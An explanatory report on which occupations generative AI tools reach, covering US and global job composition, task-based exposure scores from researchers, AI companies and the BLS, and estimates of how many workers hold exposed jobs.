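# Generative AI and Jobs Across Occupations: Which Workers the Tools Reach and What Has Changed

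## What kinds of jobs do people hold, and what does it mean for AI to reach one?

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or sound on request, after training on very large collections of existing material. It reached a mass public in November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Newer systems can also carry out long series of steps on a computer with little supervision. Because these tools produce information, they are most directly relevant to jobs that do the same, such as writing letters and reports, programming, drawing, or answering customers' questions. A large share of workers instead build, carry, cook, clean, sell over a counter or look after people. The size of that share depends on how one classifies jobs, which is less straightforward than it seems.

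### How American jobs divide

The United States had 155.5 million wage and salary jobs in May 2025, spread over about 830 occupations in 22 major groups, according to employer data in the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The largest occupation was home health and personal care aides, at 4.3 million, followed by retail salespersons and by fast food and counter workers, at 3.9 million each. Only three of the ten largest were desk jobs: general and operations managers (3.5 million), customer service representatives (2.6 million) and general office clerks (2.5 million). Software developers, who often appear in news about AI, numbered 1.7 million, fewer than the 2.2 million janitors.

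One can sort the 22 groups by what their work mainly produces. Knowledge work produces information, mostly at a computer. In-person service work is done for people who are present, and physical work builds, repairs, moves or makes material things. Most groups fit easily into one of these categories, but three do not.

| Kind of work | Occupational groups (millions of jobs, May 2025) | Total | Share if hard cases count as in-person service | Share if hard cases count as knowledge work |
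|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Office and administrative support 17.8; management 11.1; business and financial 10.5; computer and mathematical 5.3; architecture and engineering 2.6; arts, design, sports and media 2.0; science 1.5; legal 1.3 | 52.1 | 33.5% | 54.3% |
| In-person service | Food preparation and serving 13.7; healthcare support 7.9; cleaning and grounds maintenance 4.5; protective service 3.8; personal care 3.3; community and social service 2.7 | 35.8 | 43.8% | 23.0% |
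| Physical | Transport and material moving 13.7; production 8.6; construction and extraction 6.4; installation and repair 6.1; farming, fishing and forestry 0.4 | 35.2 | 22.6% | 22.6% |
| Hard to place | Sales 13.4; healthcare practitioners 9.8; education and library 9.1 | 32.3 | (in-person service) | (knowledge) |

Each group in the last row combines very different jobs. Of the 13.4 million sales jobs, 7.7 million are retail jobs held by cashiers, counter clerks and shop assistants. Another 3.9 million are held by sales representatives, who sell services such as insurance, securities and advertising, or sell goods for wholesalers and manufacturers. Their work involves more phone calls and written proposals than a cashier's. The education group includes 1.4 million college and university teachers and as many school teaching assistants. Healthcare practitioners include 3.4 million registered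 nurses, who work mostly at the bedside, and 26,770 radiologists, who work mostly at a screen.

Knowledge work accounts for one in three American jobs if these 32 million jobs are grouped with in-person service, and a majority if they are grouped with knowledge work. Whether most jobs lie outside knowledge work therefore depends on definitions, and a better survey would not settle it. The wider count does look too generous, because it includes 3.1 million cashiers. Adding only the 4.6 million sales jobs that are neither in shops nor in charge of shop staff to the narrower count raises the share to just 36.5 percent. Unless qualified, "knowledge work" means the eight groups in the table's top row.

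Even those eight groups contain exceptions. Office and administrative support includes 328,820 postal mail carriers, who walk or drive their routes, and healthcare support includes 41,550 medical transcriptionists, who type. These occupations are small compared with the totals.

The eight knowledge groups hold 33.5 percent of jobs but receive about 45 percent of total wages, estimated by multiplying each group's jobs by its mean annual pay. Adding the hard cases raises the wage share to about 68 percent. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because the Bureau calculates annual pay for most occupations as if everyone worked 2,080 hours a year, which overstates total wages in fields with many part-time workers, such as food service.

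The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey leaves out the self-employed, household workers, unpaid family workers and most farms. The Bureau's monthly household survey does include the self-employed, and it counted about 163.4 million people with work in September 2026, 2.6 million of them in agriculture. It shows more construction and extraction workers than the employer survey (7.9 million against 6.4 million), but also more managers and business and financial staff (31.9 million against 21.7 million), so the gaps in the employer survey don't appear to be limited to physical and in-person work.

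Part of that second gap comes from how jobs are classified. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *May 2025 Occupation Profiles* lists farmers and ranchers under management, and about a million of the household survey's managers and business staff work in agriculture and related industries. Another part is probably that people describe their own jobs more grandly than a payroll office would. Management, professional and office support occupations together (including teachers, nurses and social workers, but not sales) account for 55 percent of workers in the household survey and 47 percent of jobs in the employer survey. The surveys differ in date, and the first counts people while the second counts jobs. Still, including the self-employed does not shift the American mix of jobs toward manual work.

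### The rest of the world

The American mix of jobs is typical of a rich country. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, groups occupations by skill. Its *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2025) reports that 40.2 percent of the world's workers in 2023 were in elementary occupations, such as cleaning and laboring, or in skilled farming, forestry and fishing. Another 39.7 percent were clerks, service and sales workers, craft workers or machine operators. The remaining 20.1 percent were managers, professionals and technicians. This last group is only a rough stand-in for knowledge workers, since it includes doctors and teachers and leaves out clerks.

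The mix of jobs differs widely between rich and poor countries. Managers, professionals and technicians hold 44.3 percent of jobs in high-income countries, while elementary and farm occupations make up 65.5 percent of jobs in low-income countries. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) counted 916 million people working in agriculture, forestry and fishing in 2023, or 26.1 percent of all workers. In 2024, 57.8 percent of the world's workers were in informal employment, outside labor law, income tax or social protection. UN News (2026) reports that about 2.1 billion people are expected to be in informal employment this year.

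These figures count people as employed if they worked at least one hour for pay or profit in the survey week. Our World in Data's *Work and Employment* gives the example of a man who cleans windshields at a traffic light in Bogotá for whatever coins drivers hand him. He counts as one employed person, just as a salaried accountant does, so any worldwide estimate of the share of jobs within AI's reach includes workers like him in the denominator.

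### A job as a bundle of tasks

The table above treats each occupation as one thing. Economists who study technology prefer to see an occupation as a bundle of tasks, where a task is one unit of work, such as drafting a letter or lifting a patient. Registered nurses show why, because their occupation is hard to place in the table as a whole.

More than half of American nurses work in general hospitals. A nurse on a hospital ward might begin her day by reading the night shift's notes. She takes blood pressures and temperatures, gives out drugs, changes a dressing and helps a man to the bathroom. She calls the pharmacy about a dose that looks wrong. She notices that a patient's color has worsened in the past hour and fetches a doctor. She records all of this in the chart. Before the end of the day, she explains to a patient's daughter how to care for a wound at home and writes down the instructions.

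A language model can summarize the night's notes, turn a nurse's dictation into a chart entry, and put wound instructions into plain Spanish. It cannot change the dressing or get a patient to the bathroom. Checking a patient's color is somewhere in between, since software can raise an alarm from the monitors, but someone has to be there to look. AI reaches some of a nurse's tasks and not others, so the question of whether it reaches nursing has no yes or no answer.

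The gain from a tool depends on how much of the job it helps with and how much time it saves there. Let *s* be the share of working time spent on tasks the tool helps with, and *c* the fraction by which it cuts the time for those tasks. The same work then takes 1 − *sc* of the old time, and output per hour rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *sc*). If the nurse spends four hours of a twelve-hour shift reading and writing (an invented figure), and the tool halves that time, she saves two hours. Her output per hour can then rise by 20 percent. An office clerk who spends six hours of an eight-hour day on such tasks gains 60 percent with the same tool. Even a tool that cut reading and writing time to zero would raise the nurse's output per hour by only 50 percent, because the other eight hours of work would remain.

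Researchers usually base their exposure scores on task lists from O*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks, abilities and activities of each occupation. Each list describes a typical worker, but people with the same job title can do different tasks. Some 198,000 American nurses work for home health care employers, for example, and those who visit patients at home do different tasks from nurses on a surgical ward.

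### Exposure, adoption, productivity, employment

Much confusion about AI and work comes from running together four things that can come apart at every joint.

Exposure is how far an occupation's tasks match what AI can do. The nurse's charting makes her somewhat exposed whether or not her hospital has an AI tool. The ILO publishes a measure of exposure. It cautions that the measure reflects the potential to automate today's tasks and does not necessarily predict that whole jobs will be automated, since jobs may change as the tools are adopted.

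Adoption means that workers actually use the tools. For the nurse, either the hospital has to buy the software, connect it to patient records and resolve its privacy concerns, or she has to use a chatbot on her own phone without asking. Highly exposed occupations can go a long time with little adoption, and a worker in a barely exposed one may use the tools every day for the small part of the job they suit.

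Adopting an AI tool does not guarantee a change in productivity, which is output per hour worked. If AI-drafted patient notes contain errors, checking them may take as long as writing them would have. Saving time on one task can also fail to raise the output of the whole organization. A hospital that halves the time spent on notes will not treat more patients if it is short of beds.

Finally, a change in employment is a change in the number of people who hold the job. This is the change most people want to know about, and it is the furthest removed from exposure. A hospital whose nurses save two hours a shift might hire fewer nurses, let its nurses spend the time with patients, or keep staffing the same because a regulator sets the minimum. Employment can also change when the earlier links have not. An employer who only expects software to do junior work may stop hiring juniors now, and employers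 also cut hiring for many reasons unrelated to software. A fall in employment in an exposed occupation is therefore not enough to show that AI caused it.

### Automation and augmentation

Economists call it automation when a tool does a task in the worker's place, and augmentation when the worker still does the task with the tool's help. A clerk who asks a chatbot for a draft letter, corrects it and sends it is using the tool to augment their work. If the clerk's employer connects the same chatbot to its mailbox and lets it answer routine inquiries that no employee reads, the employer has automated the task.

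Whether a tool automates or augments work does not determine whether it helps or harms workers, though people commonly hear "automation" as bad and "augmentation" as good. The same tool can do both, depending on whether one looks at the task or the worker. A program that writes a nurse's chart entries from start to finish automates that task but augments the nurse, who has more time for everything else. Augmentation can also eliminate jobs. If a tool helps each of ten clerks do twice as much work and there is no more work to be had, the firm needs only five clerks, even though the tool has not fully taken over any of their tasks.

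### When productivity raises employment and when it lowers it

The key question is whether there is more work to be had, which depends on how customers respond when the work gets cheaper. In a hypothetical market, 100 clerks each prepare 10 insurance files a day, 1,000 in all. A clerk costs $200 a day, so the labor for each file costs $20, which for simplicity is also the full price. A tool then raises each clerk's output by a quarter, to 12.5 files a day. The labor cost per file falls to $16, and competition lowers the price to match.

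If customers want the same 1,000 files as before, 80 clerks can do them and 20 lose their jobs. If the lower price raises demand to 1,250 files, all 100 are still needed. If demand rises to about 1,560, the work takes 125 clerks, so the tool has created 25 jobs. The number of jobs stays the same when demand grows in the same proportion as output per worker.

Economists measure the response with the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Employment is the quantity sold divided by output per worker, *A*. If the price is inversely proportional to *A*, the quantity sold is proportional to *A* to the power ε, and employment is proportional to *A* to the power (ε − 1). Higher productivity therefore raises employment in the occupation if ε is above one and lowers it if ε is below one. The three cases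 in the example have elasticities of zero, one and two.

Relaxing the rule's assumptions mostly leaves less work for the clerks. If firms keep the saving as profit, the price and demand do not change, and there is again work for only 80 clerks. If labor is only half the cost of a file, so that a $40 file now sells for $36, an elasticity of one leaves work for about 89 clerks, and the break-even elasticity rises to a little over two. The rule also assumes that every file still needs a clerk. Once software handles a file from beginning to end, extra demand requires more computing but creates no extra jobs.

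Farming is the usual example of weak demand. When food gets cheaper, people eat a little more and spend most of the savings on other things. Agriculture employs 1.6 percent of American workers, compared with 26.1 percent of workers worldwide. Our World in Data describes how workers generally move from farms into industry and then services as a country grows richer. Farm productivity is only one cause of this shift, but the shift is hard to imagine without it.

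Productivity gains affect total employment differently from employment in a single occupation, because people who leave one occupation can take up another. According to the ILO, output per worker worldwide rose by 17.9 percent between 2014 and 2024, and employment rose by 13.2 percent. Population growth accounts for a good part of the rise in employment, and neither figure measures what happened in any particular occupation. The simple rule also fits nursing badly because patients seldom choose how much care to buy based on its price. If software made nurses a fifth more productive, the number of nurses would depend less on the elasticity of demand than on what insurers and governments agreed to pay for and how many patients now go without care.

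## How do researchers measure which occupations are exposed?

Researchers calculate an occupation's exposure score by breaking the occupation into parts, marking each part for how well AI can handle it, and averaging the marks. The parts may be tasks, abilities or broader work activities. The marks may come from ratings by people or a language model, or from records of what people use a chatbot for. Two teams can therefore give the same occupation very different scores without either having made a mistake.

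### Rating tasks one at a time

Most later work relies on scores from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The researchers started from O*NET's list of 19,265 tasks and judged whether access to a language model would at least halve the time a person needs for each one, with no loss of quality. They counted quality as equal if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Three of the four authors were at OpenAI.

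Each task received one of three labels. A task is directly exposed if a chatbot alone could halve the time it takes, and software-enabled if the chatbot alone could not but software built on top of the model could. The software-enabled group also includes image generation. A task is unexposed if a model would not halve the time or would make the result worse.

If *d* is the share of an occupation's tasks that are directly exposed and *e* the share that are software-enabled, the three scores are:

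- α = *d*, meant as a lower bound
- β = *d* + 0.5*e*, the authors' preferred score
- ζ = *d* + *e*, meant as an upper bound

The half weight in β allows for the investment that someone has to make before the software exists and works.

Suppose an insurance claims assistant has ten tasks. Three are directly exposed: drafting letters, summarizing reports and translating customers' emails. Four are software-enabled: searching the firm's policy records, updating the claims database, checking invoices and sorting incoming mail by urgency. The other three are not exposed: inspecting damaged cars, meeting claimants on site and moving archive boxes. α counts only the directly exposed tasks, so it is 0.3. β adds the software-enabled tasks at half weight, which makes it 0.5, and ζ adds them at full weight, which makes it 0.7.

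Those figures weight all tasks equally. Eloundou and colleagues gave tasks that O*NET marks as "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones in their main averages. If the claims assistant's three directly exposed tasks were supplemental and the other seven core, the scores would drop to 0.18, 0.41 and 0.65.

If the claims assistant's ten tasks all take equal time and the tools halve the time spent on the exposed ones, the time-saving formula from the previous section gives an 18 percent rise in output per hour from the chatbot alone, and 54 percent once all the extra software exists. A β of 0.5 does not mean that AI can do half the job or save half the working day.

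Across occupations, human raters' scores averaged 0.14 for α, 0.30 for β and 0.46 for ζ. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, rated the same tasks, and its scores averaged 0.14, 0.34 and 0.55. More than half of the measured exposure therefore depended on software that mostly did not exist yet in 2023.

The raters agreed less than those averages suggest. Human raters and GPT-4 gave the same answer on direct exposure for about 81 percent of tasks, but each marked only about one task in seven as directly exposed, and two raters doing that at random would agree about 75 percent of the time. The correlation between their ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, was just 0.22 on direct exposure, or whether a plain chatbot was enough to help with a task. It was 0.65 on ζ, or whether AI might eventually help. Averaging over a whole occupation cancels out some of these differences.

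Some of the problems came from the rating procedure. The human raters mostly judged general work activities without knowing which occupations performed them. Casino cashiers and online merchants both "execute sales or other financial transactions", though cashiers do it across a counter and merchants do it on a screen. Barbers received a fairly high exposure score. The raters knew language models well but not most of the occupations, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that good labeling would need to involve people who do the work.

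The 50 percent threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, by their own account. A task on which AI saves 45 percent of the time counts as unexposed, while savings of 50 and 95 percent count the same. In *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) lowered the threshold to 25 percent for Britain and counted only savings beyond those from existing tools. They also had language models spread probabilities across the labels instead of choosing one, so a task such as "problem solving" could be partly exposed.

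### Rating abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) measured exposure through the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks. Their index, as Steele and Cruz (2026) describe it in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, starts from ten AI applications that were improving fast, including reading comprehension, translation, image recognition and abstract strategy games. For each application, 200 people recruited on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk judged whether it could be used for each of the 52 abilities that O*NET lists, such as written comprehension. An occupation's score is the average of these results across its abilities, weighted by how much each ability matters in the job.

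If written comprehension scored 0.8 for AI and manual dexterity 0.1 (invented numbers), an occupation where comprehension has three times the weight of dexterity would score (3 × 0.8 + 0.1) / 4, or 0.63. With the weights reversed, it would score 0.28. Felten, Raj and Seamans then rescaled the results so that their 774 occupations average zero. The actual scores run from −2.67 to 1.53, so they show whether one occupation is more exposed than another, but not what percentage of an occupation AI can do.

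The index doesn't rely on ratings of individual tasks, so it avoids disputes over whether a given task would take half the time with AI. Its weakness is that it treats reading ability as equally exposed to AI in two jobs that need the same ability for very different purposes.

### Records of actual use

Both methods rely on someone's opinion of what AI could do. Since 2025, chatbot companies have published measures based on how people use their products.

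Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, calls its measure observed exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, built it from Claude traffic in August and November 2025, which Anthropic had matched to O*NET tasks. A task scores above zero only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as directly exposed or software-enabled and it appears often enough in work-related Claude use. Steele and Cruz put that cutoff at 100 queries. A task that meets both conditions scores 0.5 + 0.5*a*, where *a* is the automated share of its use, so a purely augmented task scores 0.5 and a fully automated one scores 1. An occupation's score is the average over all its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

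Suppose four of the claims assistant's seven exposed tasks pass the cutoff. Claude does one entirely on its own (score 1), does another on its own half the time (0.75), and only assists with the other two (0.5 each). If all ten tasks take equal time, observed exposure is 2.75 / 10, or about 0.28, though people use Claude for 40 percent of the tasks.

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) points out that Massenkoff and McCrory also used Claude to set the time weights, by asking it to estimate how long workers spend on each task. This is probably less of a problem than it sounds, since they report that the ranking of occupations barely changes under other reasonable choices. Computer programmers rank highest, at 75 percent, while cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics are at zero.

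Microsoft's measure uses older data and a different unit. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, took a random sample of about 100,000 American conversations with the free chatbot Copilot from January to September 2024, and another 100,000 that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. OpenAI's model GPT-4o matched each conversation to O*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, which are broader than tasks and shared across occupations. The applicability score of occupation *i* adds up, over its activities *j*,

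score = Σ [*f* ≥ 0.05%] × *c* × *s* × *w*

Here *f* is the activity's share of Copilot use, and the bracket equals 1 if that share reaches the cutoff and 0 otherwise. The completion rate *c* is the fraction of conversations in which Copilot finished what the user wanted. The scope *s* is the fraction in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and *w* is the activity's weight in the occupation. An activity with a weight of 0.25, a completion rate of 0.8 and a scope of 0.5 adds 0.10 to the score if its share of use reaches the cutoff, but nothing if its share is 0.04 percent, which is below the cutoff.

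Tomlinson and colleagues compute this twice, once for what the user is trying to do and once for what the chatbot does in reply, and average the two. These can differ, as when a user wants to repair something and the chatbot explains how. For the chatbot's side, they give less weight to activities that involve physical tasks.

Media and communication workers score 0.38 on this measure, while home health aides and nursing assistants score 0.04. Some scores in between are harder to believe. Retail sales workers score 0.30 and lawyers and judges 0.17, probably because answering customers' questions is a common use of Copilot and the measure can't distinguish a question typed at home from one asked in a store. Legal support workers, most of them paralegals, score 0.06, the same as farm workers.

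Both companies use classifiers that match conversations to tasks or activities, not to the user's job. A homeowner's question about a leaking tap can therefore count toward a plumber's activities, though Anthropic tries to include only work-related use.

| Measure | What gets a mark | Who or what marks it | State of AI | Reading of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | O*NET tasks | Human raters and GPT-4 | Early 2023 | 0 to 1, in three versions |
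| Felten, Raj and Seamans | 52 abilities | Crowdworkers | Ten applications, about 2020 | Relative to an average of zero |
| Massenkoff and McCrory (Anthropic) | O*NET tasks | Claude logs and the 2023 task ratings | August and November 2025 | 0 to 1, half weight for augmentation |
| Tomlinson and colleagues (Microsoft) | 332 work activities | Copilot logs, sorted by GPT-4o | January to September 2024 | 0 to 1, best for comparisons |

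### The gap between possible and observed use

Massenkoff and McCrory compared the two kinds of measure. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory help with 94 percent of tasks, according to the 2023 ratings, but observed exposure was 33 percent. People often cite this comparison to say that AI has a long way to go even in the work it suits best.

Much of the gap between rated exposure and actual use is real. Massenkoff and McCrory list legal limits, missing software and the need for a person to check the output as reasons. Their example is authorizing drug refills, which the 2023 raters marked as directly exposed but which did not appear in Claude's traffic. A model could write the message, but a clinic has other reasons not to hand over the job.

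The 33 percent figure can understate how much people use AI at work. It gives helper use half weight, so tasks that people bring to Claude could make up anywhere from 33 to 66 percent of working time. It also leaves out the use of other companies' tools and any task that falls below the cutoff. The 94 percent figure is based on what a model could do in early 2023, with a 2,000-word limit on input and no access to recent facts. That ceiling has since risen for work that needs long documents or many steps on a computer.

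Tasks that the 2023 raters marked as directly exposed account for 68 percent of Claude use, and those they marked as unexposed account for 3 percent. This supports the ratings as a guide to where people find language models useful. It can't show how far use will spread among the exposed tasks, and *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) warns that observed use can badly understate what AI can do wherever organizations are slow to adopt it.

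Observed exposure is not independent proof of adoption, because a task rated zero in 2023 scores zero however often people now use Claude for it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) makes this objection to another score that combines platform use with theoretical ratings.

### The official categories

In August 2026 the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published its own classification to accompany its job projections for 2025–35. The classification, described in BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, combines five existing sources. Three are theoretical: the ability index of Felten, Raj and Seamans, the task ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, and ratings that Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang produced by having the older model GPT-3.5 Turbo apply the same rubric as Eloundou and colleagues. The other two are the Anthropic and Microsoft measures.

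The sources use incompatible scales, so BLS first converted every score into a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a lower score. For Eloundou and colleagues, it took the median rank across six versions of the score, three from human raters and three from GPT-4. It then gave each of 831 occupations two numbers, the median of its three theoretical ranks and the median of its two observed ranks. An occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and observed ranks of 0.7 and 0.3 would get 0.8 and 0.5. A clustering algorithm used these two numbers to sort the occupations into four categories: low, moderate, high and very high. BLS estimated the rank when a source did not cover an occupation, which happened for 211 of the 4,155 combinations of occupation and source.

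Using the median keeps one outlying source from deciding an occupation's category, but it helps less when sources share a flaw, as these do. Eisfeldt and colleagues used the rubric from Eloundou and colleagues, and Anthropic uses the Eloundou ratings to decide which tasks can count, so three of the five sources rely on one framework. Ranks also discard the level of exposure, so they would stay the same if every occupation became twice as exposed.

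BLS acknowledges that its theoretical sources assume AI as it stood in mid-2023 or earlier, and that most sources leave out image and video generation. It also notes that the usage data may overrepresent early adopters. The categories do not separate automation from augmentation, and BLS says they do not predict employment, wages, productivity or how likely employers are to adopt AI.

### Do the measures agree?

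The measures mostly agree on the broad picture. Across occupations weighted by employment, Microsoft's scores and those of Eloundou and colleagues have a correlation of 0.73, which is high for measures with such different methods.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores jobs by whether an AI system could learn their tasks through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It first screens out physical tasks, then rates the rest. Across all tasks, the resulting job scores have a correlation of about 0.92 with β. When both measures leave out physical tasks, the correlation falls to between 0.38 and 0.43, depending on which model did the rating. Some of that drop is mechanical, since removing the cases that differ most tends to shrink a correlation. Even so, the measures agree mainly that AI does little for physical tasks, and they agree much less about which desk jobs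 are more exposed than others.

Exposure scores also depend on the rater. Michelle Yin and two co-authors gave the 2023 rubric and the same task descriptions to GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that 14 to 51 percent of the average job's tasks were rated as exposed, depending on the model. The share of occupations rated high-risk was 3 percent with one model and 51 percent with another, and the models' rankings of occupations barely correlated. IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, written by one of the co-authors, describes the 14-to-51 range as a share of occupations instead. It also reports that conclusions about local employment reverse depending on which model is used.

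*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yin's raters disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix thinking with physical work, which would seem to include the nurses of the previous section. Results for purely physical and purely linguistic work were stable. Newer models do not always disagree so widely. The three raters in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, all 2026 models, produced average exposures of 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 on a scale of 100. The rubric may explain this agreement, because it makes the rater settle the physical question first, which leaves less room for interpretation.

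Older scores disagree with newer ones because they measure different technologies. Frey and Osborne based their widely quoted estimates from the 2010s on 70 jobs that they labeled by hand as automatable or not, and they assumed that creativity and social skill would limit automation. Webb's index counts overlaps between patents and task descriptions, and patents are skewed toward hardware. Lund and colleagues cite work by Frank and co-authors, who found that the scores of the past decade correlate weakly and sometimes negatively with each other, and that five scores combined predict the risk of unemployment much better than any one alone.

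Many occupations also rank differently on measures of possible AI use than on measures of actual use. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* shows this with a comparison from the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, which charted several measures of each kind. A study can therefore find an effect of "AI exposure" with one kind of measure and miss it with the other.

Measures built on nearly identical data can still give different levels of exposure. Steele and Cruz built one from a week of Claude queries in August 2025. They found no queries for 85 percent of tasks, and assumed that AI could absorb 5 percent of the work in those tasks and up to 80 percent in the tasks with the most queries. On Claude data alone, their average occupation was 14.5 percent exposed. The average under Anthropic's observed exposure, which draws partly on the same month's traffic, is 8 percent.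 Nobody measured the 5 and 80 percent figures, so the gap between the two averages reflects assumptions more than the jobs themselves.

Henseke and colleagues used British data to test which measure best predicts whether workers report using AI. A one-standard-deviation rise in their own index was associated with a 12-percentage-point rise in the probability of use, and the indices of Felten, Webb and a third team added no significant predictive power. But Henseke's index had an advantage because it drew on what each surveyed worker said about their own job, while the others used only job titles.

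### One company's users are not the workforce

Usage measures depend on who uses the tool, a problem that expert ratings lack. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) compared each occupational group's share of Claude conversations with its share of American jobs. Computer and mathematical work accounts for 3.4 percent of jobs, but 32 percent of conversations in the consumer product and 52 percent in the business channel. Food preparation and serving accounts for 8.8 percent of jobs and 0.7 percent of consumer conversations.

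A platform's score for an occupation is roughly ψ*E* plus some error, where *E* is true exposure and ψ is the occupation's share of conversations divided by its share of jobs. If ψ is high in the same occupations where *E* is high, the score exaggerates the differences between occupations. Collecting more conversations does not correct this, because they would come from the same sort of people.

Yin and Ogut tested how much the source of the conversation shares matters by comparing ten variants from Claude and Copilot while keeping the 2023 task ratings and the statistical design fixed. The estimated link between exposure and employment varied by a factor of 1.9. Replacing data from Claude's consumer channel with data from its business channel reversed the estimate's sign. When they reweighted occupations to match the workforce, the estimate shrank by 42 percent for Copilot and by 93 percent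 for Claude, which left nothing distinguishable from zero.

This objection is serious, but it affects some measures more than others. Yin and Ogut rebuilt Anthropic's measure by multiplying task ratings by conversation shares. Massenkoff and McCrory instead describe a cutoff, under which a task with 100,000 queries counts no more than one with 200. The cutoff removes most of the exaggeration for programmers, but tasks in occupations whose workers rarely use Claude may never reach it, even where AI would be useful. Microsoft's cutoff works similarly, and Tomlinson and colleagues present it as partial protection against the peculiarities of their users.

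Reweighting may also remove too much. Programmers are overrepresented among Claude's users partly because Claude is good at programming, and reweighting discards that information about exposure. Yin and Ogut treat the raw and reweighted estimates as the ends of a range that contains the true effect. For Claude, that range is so wide that the data support few firm conclusions.

### Tasks that depend on one another

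All of these scores add up separate parts of a job as though each were independent of the others. Eloundou and colleagues wrote that if jobs cannot be split up this way, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". BLS lists the same assumption as a limitation of all five sources.

One reason to worry about the scores described above is that they don't reflect the order of tasks. A working day might include four half-hour tasks that AI can do alone, with a person needing 20 minutes to check the results each time the work comes back. If the four tasks follow one another, AI does them in one run, the person checks once, and the day is 100 minutes shorter. If other tasks separate them, the person checks four times and saves only 40 minutes. Cohere (2026), the AI company where Lund and colleagues work, reports that the sequence and adjacency of tasks matter as much as the raw share of exposed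 tasks, and change which occupations look most at risk.

The tasks AI does not reach also matter. Massenkoff and McCrory cite Gans and Goldfarb, who apply an "O-ring" model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, one badly done task spoils the whole job, and employment may not react until AI has reached every task. If so, employment in an occupation with an exposure score of 0.9 could behave more like employment in one at 0.3 than in one at 1.0. Hampole and co-authors argue that average exposure lowers demand for workers, but that exposure concentrated in a few tasks can offset the loss.

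Autor and Thompson also ask whether AI takes over an occupation's expert tasks or its simple ones. According to Steele and Cruz, they show that automating the expert tasks opens the occupation to more people and lowers its pay, while automating the simple tasks has the opposite effects. Two occupations with a β of 0.5 could therefore see opposite changes in pay and in how many people can enter them.

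## What share of workers hold exposed jobs?

The belief that generative AI passes most workers by rests on a short argument:

1. The tools assist tasks that people do with text, code and images on a computer.
2. Most workers spend most of their time on other tasks.
3. The tools therefore directly affect only a minority of workers.

Usage records support the starting point, since people rarely use Claude for tasks that raters considered unexposed. Task ratings and surveys can test the claim about working time. But even if that claim is true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A tool that halves a ward nurse's reading and writing clearly affects her work, even though she spends most of her shift on other tasks. The argument holds only if a tool has to cover more than half of a job before it counts as reaching the worker. Researchers set very different thresholds, and their estimates range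 from 3 to 94 percent of workers.

### Jobs with half their tasks exposed

In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues measured exposure using β, a score that gives software-enabled tasks half weight. They reported that about 80 percent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent were in occupations with at least half exposed.

British data show a similar share of exposed jobs at the high bar. Henseke and colleagues scored individual jobs from a 2023–24 survey and found that 13 percent had at least half of their tasks exposed, while 94 percent had at least a fifth. The average score was 0.40, and the middle 80 percent of jobs scored between 0.23 and 0.51. Information technology professionals, the top-scoring occupation, averaged 0.518. Lowering the bar from 0.5 to 0.4 would probably raise the share of British jobs counted as highly exposed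 from 13 percent to about half.

The British floor is high partly because the survey asked about up to 44 work activities, of which only four were physical. The index also weights each activity by how important the worker said it was, not by the hours spent on it. If a warehouse worker spends most of the day lifting but calls teamwork and careful listening essential, those two partly exposed activities still count heavily. The 94 percent figure therefore probably overstates how much of a manual worker's time the tools could affect.

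The weight on software matters even more for the claim about working time. In the average British job, a chatbot alone could speed up 26 percent of tasks, and another 27 percent would need extra software or image recognition. The exposed share is 40 percent if the second group counts at half weight and 53 percent if it counts fully, in which case the average British worker spends most of the job on exposed tasks. Now that AI systems can handle long series of steps, full weight is a more reasonable choice than it was in 2023, at least for measuring what the tools could do if employers set them up.

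### OpenAI's sorting of American jobs

OpenAI's own economists counted American jobs in a way that also considers what happens after a tool speeds up the work. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, sorted 921 occupations, covering about 148 million jobs, by three yes-or-no questions:

- Can workers in the occupation use AI extensively? Where the answer is no, Richmond expects less immediate change (46 percent of jobs).
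- If they can, does AI use probably reduce the number of workers needed? Where it does not, the occupation may grow (12 percent).
- If it does, could the work go on with much less human involvement? A no means that the occupation will reorganize around the tasks people still do (24 percent), and a yes means high automation risk (18 percent).

The answer to the middle question is yes for 42 percent of jobs, though the 18 percent figure is the most likely to be quoted. Richmond acknowledges that employment may fall in the reorganizing group too. A law firm may still need a lawyer for every case but need fewer lawyers if each handles more cases and lower fees bring in few new clients.

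By the opening question alone, 54 percent of American jobs are exposed. Richmond also gives each group's average exposure, meaning the share of working time spent on tasks a language model could speed up, with or without extra software. It is 90 percent in the high-risk group, 72 percent in the growing group, 67 percent in the reorganizing group and 27 percent in the rest. Weighted by each group's share of jobs, these averages also come to 54 percent, which is a coincidence. So on the widest definition, slightly more than half of American working time is exposed. That is close to the British result, though the two teams used different task lists and different cutoffs for a worthwhile saving.

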